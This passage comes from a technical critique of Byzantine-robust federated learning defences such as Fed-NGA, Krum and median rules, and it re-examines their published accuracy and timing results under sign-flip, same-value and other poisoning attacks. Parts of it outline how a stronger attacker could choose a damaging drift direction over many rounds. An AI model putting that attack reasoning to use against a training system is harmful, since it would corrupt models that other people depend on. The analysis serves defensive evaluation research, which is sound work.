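Fed-NGA came first in 11 of the 20 settings, but when 40% of clients were malicious, the sign-flip attack reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, no better than guessing. The second number in each cell overstates how well the competing methods would do in practice, because a server cannot know in advance which rule will suit the attack. With 30% malicious clients, every method's accuracy fell below 23% under at least one attack.

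The sign-flip results fit the alignment inequality. To withstand the attack, the average cosine between the honest uploads and their sum must exceed 0.25 when 20% of clients are malicious, 0.43 at 30% and 0.67 at 40%. At 40%, Fed-NGA still learned on CIFAR10 but learned nothing on TinyImageNet, which suggests that the honest clients' uploads were less aligned from the start on TinyImageNet.

Making the TinyImageNet clients' data slightly more uneven, with β = 0.4 instead of 0.6, lowered the result from 13.4% to 0.1% when 30% of clients were malicious. When 20% were malicious, the same change lowered it by only three points. A threshold would produce this pattern, although nobody measured the cosines. Slow progress over only 100 rounds may also have contributed.

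Krum kept between 32% and 37% accuracy under sign-flip at every share of malicious clients. Zuo and colleagues suggest that MobileNetV3's larger parameter count may suit Krum, but the length of the attack vector is a simpler explanation. With 35 honest clients, −3 times the sum of their uploads is 105 times as long as the average, so Krum never selects it and follows one honest client instead. Under FoE, Krum fell to the level of guessing, probably because a shorter reversed vector lies close enough to the honest uploads for Krum to select it. Fed-NGA cannot use the vector's length in either case.

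The TinyImageNet runs probably fine-tuned a pretrained network rather than training one from scratch. At 32 images per client, 100 rounds process 160,000 images, or 1.6 passes over the training set. A network trained from scratch would be unlikely to reach 57% accuracy after so little training.

### One direction, repeated every round

The same-value attack does more harm as the share of Byzantine clients grows, and on TinyImageNet the harm grows at an increasing rate. The MNIST columns come from the 2024 version of the paper, which used LeNet, 100 clients and 10,000 rounds.

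| Byzantine share | MNIST, β = 0.2, Fed-NGA | MNIST, β = 0.2, coordinate-wise median | TinyImageNet, β = 0.6, Fed-NGA | TinyImageNet, β = 0.6, coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 96.4% | 57.0% | 48.5% |
| 10% | 95.7% | 94.4% | 55.4% | 42.2% |
| 20% | 89.6% | 93.4% | 49.3% | 41.1% |
| 30% | 82.6% | 74.8% | 22.7% | 46.0% |
| 40% | 80.4% | 50.9% | 2.2% | 50.4% |

A vector of ones is almost perpendicular to a typical gradient, so it hardly slows the descent in any one round, but it does damage through drift that accumulates over many rounds. In the CIFAR10 runs, attackers with a 30% share could lower every parameter by up to 0.14 over 500 rounds, about eight times a typical parameter's starting size. This simple estimate ignores the honest clients' updates, which would counteract the drift. The Gaussian attack causes less drift because its random pushes mostly cancel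 out.

Lowering all the parameters together may also be especially harmful. In many networks, each unit outputs zero when its weighted input is negative, so the next layer receives only non-negative values. Lowering every weight by the same amount therefore lowers every unit's weighted input, and many units may then output only zero. A random change of the same length would raise some weights and lower others. Zuo and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unknown whether many units output only zero in the Fed-NGA runs.

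On TinyImageNet, the median oddly scored higher with 40% attackers than with none, by nine points at β = 0.4. Zuo and colleagues concluded that the same-value attack was not a reasonable test on this dataset. The attack is certainly weak against a median. If the attackers' value of 1 is larger than every honest entry, a 40% share of attackers only moves the median to about the 83rd percentile of the honest values. The server therefore still uses a value that an honest client sent, which explains why the attack did little damage. It does not explain why the score was higher with attackers than without them.

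### A lead that exists without attackers

On CIFAR10 with LeNet and β = 0.6, Fed-NGA beat the best other method by these margins:

| Attack | Fed-NGA's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4 |
| Gaussian | 2.4 to 5.3 |
| Sign-flip | 3.3 to 5.5 |
| LIE | 3.3 to 5.8 |
| FoE | 5.9 to 38.9 |

Compared with training without attackers, Fed-NGA's lead over plain averaging was much larger only under the FoE attack. Under the Gaussian, sign-flip and LIE attacks, the lead mostly stayed about the same or shrank. The lead without attackers cannot come from protection, because every client is honest in that case.

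The learning rates are a likely cause of Fed-NGA's lead, since it started at 1.2 on TinyImageNet and the other methods started at 0.01. Methods can reasonably use different rates, but a fair comparison would tune the rate for each one. A poorly chosen rate for plain averaging would produce the same lead.

The 2024 tests used a learning rate of 0.02 for every method, and plain averaging did slightly better than Fed-NGA without attackers. With LeNet on MNIST, plain averaging scored 98.8% against Fed-NGA's 98.4% at β = 0.6, and 98.9% against 98.0% at β = 0.2. The gap more than doubled as the clients' data became more uneven, as expected from the bias of the normalised mean. A shared rate can also skew the comparison, because 0.02 means a different step length for each method. Together, the two versions show that the ranking without attackers depends on the learning rates.

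The same 2024 tests indicate how sensitive Fed-NGA is to uneven data. According to the paper's text, lowering β from 0.6 to 0.2 reduced accuracy by 0.03 to 0.1 percentage points under the sign-flip and Gaussian attacks, but the paper's own results show a drop of 0.4 to 1.1 points. Even the larger drop is small, but MNIST is an easy dataset, and sampling noise was low because each client's batch of 512 images covered most of the roughly 600 it held on average.

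### Other weaknesses of the tests

Zuo and colleagues report the highest test accuracy reached during each run, so a model that reaches 50% and then collapses still scores 50%. Without clean test data, a server's operator would not know when to stop training and might end up with a much worse model. This matters most for the same-value attack, whose damage builds up over time, so the final accuracy on CIFAR10 could be well below the reported 29.2%.

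Some of the attacks were also too weak to test a defence well, because they left an undefended server with most of its accuracy. On TinyImageNet with 40% attackers, plain averaging still reached 34% accuracy under the Gaussian attack and 43% under LIE.

Each setting has one reported result, with no measure of variation between runs. Small leads are therefore hard to interpret, such as the 0.2-point lead over MCA under LIE at a 40% share on TinyImageNet. In similar tests by Bolatov and colleagues, the standard deviation of MNIST accuracy across random seeds was often more than four points.

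Most importantly, the experiments do not include an attack designed for the normalised mean. In a single round, an attacker that knows only the honest uploads can hardly do better than sign-flip, because no other unit vector opposes the honest sum more strongly. Over many rounds, however, the attacker can keep pushing the network in one direction, chosen for the harm it does. Even an arbitrary direction, a vector of ones, removed almost half of Fed-NGA's accuracy on CIFAR10. An attacker with some data of its own could simulate training under several candidate directions and use the most harmful one. The published figure of 29.2% is therefore an optimistic estimate of how Fed-NGA would do against a capable attacker with a 30% share. All five attacks are also untargeted, so the tests provide no evidence about hidden triggers.

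### Running times

In the 2024 tests, Fed-NGA took 40% longer than plain averaging to aggregate the uploads over 10,000 rounds. The geometric median took 45 times as long as Fed-NGA, and the coordinate-wise median took 150 times as long. In the later MNIST tests with LeNet, Fed-NGA took about 0.05 seconds for 500 rounds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the coordinate-wise median. None of these times includes training.

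Attacks slowed the iterative methods far more than the others. On MNIST, MCA took 1.4 seconds without an attack and 866 seconds when sign-flip attackers held 40% of the weight. But this kind of slowdown depends on the software. The same attack slowed centred clipping by a factor of 180 on CIFAR10 but only 1.5 on TinyImageNet. Limiting the number of iterations would prevent the problem but reduce accuracy somewhat.

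The timings are also not reliable to the four digits reported. Fed-NGA performs the same operations under every attack, but its TinyImageNet times range from 0.19 to 0.38 seconds. On MNIST and CIFAR10, Fed-NGA, MCA and centred clipping each have the same times under sign-flip and FoE, to the last digit, in every setting. Separate measurements would not agree so exactly, so one set of figures probably appears twice. The timings are credible evidence of the large differences between methods, but not of twofold differences.

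### Normalising after aggregation: MNIST and a small language model

Two papers from 2026 test server-side normalisation. Their results say little about Fed-NGA, because the two methods respond differently to the same attack. For example, suppose twenty honest workers all upload g, with unit vector u along g, and five attackers upload a negative multiple of it. (The table is elementary arithmetic and uses no robust rule.)

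| Attackers upload | Plain mean | Plain mean, then normalised | Each upload normalised, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1g | 0.78g | u | 0.6u |
| −g | 0.6g | u | 0.6u |
| −5g | −0.2g | −u | 0.6u |

Server-side normalisation completely undoes an attack that only shortens the average. If the attack reverses the average, however, the server takes a full step in the wrong direction. Normalising each client's upload gives the same result in all three cases, which reduces the damage from the strongest attack but increases the damage from the weakest.

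Bolatov and colleagues tested Byz-NSGDM by training a small three-layer network on MNIST with twenty workers, three of them Byzantine. They sorted the images by digit before dividing them, so the workers' data differed far more than in the Fed-NGA tests. The server mixed each upload with its nearest neighbours before applying Krum, the geometric median or a coordinate-wise rule.

When the attackers reversed their own gradients, Byz-NSGDM reached 86.0% to 86.1%. The same method without normalisation reached 81.8% with a falling learning rate and 76.5% to 78.8% with a constant one. Bolatov and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each configuration, so the gain of about four points over the falling-rate version is stronger evidence for normalisation than it would be with untuned rates. They averaged three runs per configuration.

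Normalisation made little difference under the other two attacks, where all methods scored between 88% and 96%. In one, the attackers trained on labels shifted by five digits. In the other, called "mimic", the attackers behaved honestly for 50 rounds and then sent −2 times the honest average. This is different from the "mimic" attack in which Byzantine clients copy one honest client.

The language test used a model with 0.4 million parameters that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's works. Each worker received continuous stretches of text. Performance was measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely characters the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Byz-NSGDM ended between 10.1 and 10.7 under three attacks, while all methods ranged from about 10 to 12. With only 65 possible characters, a perplexity of 10 means that the models had learnt fairly little, so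 the test provides little evidence about well-trained language models.

Bolatov and colleagues also varied the settings of Byz-NSGDM on MNIST. The method worked better when the newest gradient had a weight of 10% or less, but the best learning rate differed between configurations. A server under attack would have to find that rate without a reliable measure of accuracy.

### Normalised updates in the Muon tests

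Malinovsky and colleagues compared their robust version of Muon with server-side normalisation. Twenty-five workers trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR10, and five of them were Byzantine in the attacked runs. The data were split very unevenly among the workers, with β = 0.1. The server averaged the workers' momenta in buckets of two, took an approximate geometric median and then applied the kind of update being tested.

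With Euclidean normalisation, accuracy was 49.0% without an attack. It fell to 42.3% when the attackers sent −0.1 times the honest average and to 34.8% when they sent −1 times that average. Fed-NGA would treat these two uploads identically because they point in the same direction. Their length matters here because the server takes the geometric median before it normalises. The lowest accuracy, 30.4%, came from an attack that shifts each coordinate of the honest average in the direction opposite to its sign, by an amount that depends on the spread of the honest uploads.

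Smaller tests on three other datasets compare normalised and ordinary updates after the same robust rule:

| Dataset | Update | No attack | −0.1 × honest average | −1 × honest average | Coordinate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 86.4% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| MNIST | Normalised | 95.3% | 92.2% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 73.9% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
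| Fashion-MNIST | Normalised | 79.4% | 77.1% | 72.5% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 19.1% | 9.6% | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Normalised | 29.8% | 21.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |

Normalised updates scored higher in every column, including the one without an attack. On MNIST, the −1 attack lowered their accuracy by 7.8 points, compared with 20.8 for ordinary updates. On CIFAR-100, it lowered their accuracy by 13.9 points, compared with 12.9 for ordinary updates. Malinovsky and colleagues chose the learning rates on CIFAR10 and did not adjust them for these datasets. Ordinary updates reached 86.4% accuracy on MNIST without an attack, which suggests that they were too short.

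Normalisation helped most clearly in a 38-million-parameter language model trained on short stories by seven honest workers, with two additional messages per round. When those two messages were −5 times the honest average, perplexity per byte rose from 5.0 to 8.0 with ordinary updates but stayed at 3.6 with normalised ones. The robust rule probably kept the right direction but returned a shorter vector, and normalisation restored the length of the step. The best learning rate for ordinary updates was the highest tried, so a higher rate might have narrowed the gap.

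A robust aggregation rule was still needed after normalisation. Under the original mild attacks, plain averaging in buckets did at least as well as the geometric median. Malinovsky and colleagues then gave the attackers enough information to test four possible uploads against the geometric median in each round and send the one that left the least progress along the honest average. With Muon updates, plain averaging fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, while the geometric median fell from 88.1% to 36.5%. A similar one-round search against Fed-NGA would select sign-flip, so finding anything new would require measuring damage over many rounds.

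Muon reached 88.0% on CIFAR10 without an attack and 74.0% under the coordinate-shift attack, far above Euclidean normalisation. Much of this gap comes from Muon learning faster. Malinovsky and colleagues also started both kinds of update from the same trained models and continued for 200 rounds, normalising each layer's parameters separately in the Euclidean version. Without an attack, Muon scored 91.4% and Euclidean normalisation 90.8%. When attackers sent −5 times the honest average, Muon scored 85.0% and Euclidean normalisation 82.4%. Fed-NGA's lead on CIFAR10 should be tested the same way, with all methods starting from equally good models.

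Average accuracy also concealed poor results on individual classes, which matters for clients with unusual data. In the main CIFAR10 tests with the residual network, the model trained with Euclidean normalisation correctly classified only 14.6% of the images in its worst class without an attack, and less than 2% under every attack. The Fed-NGA results include no accuracy by class or client, so they cannot show whether the defence reduced accuracy for a minority.
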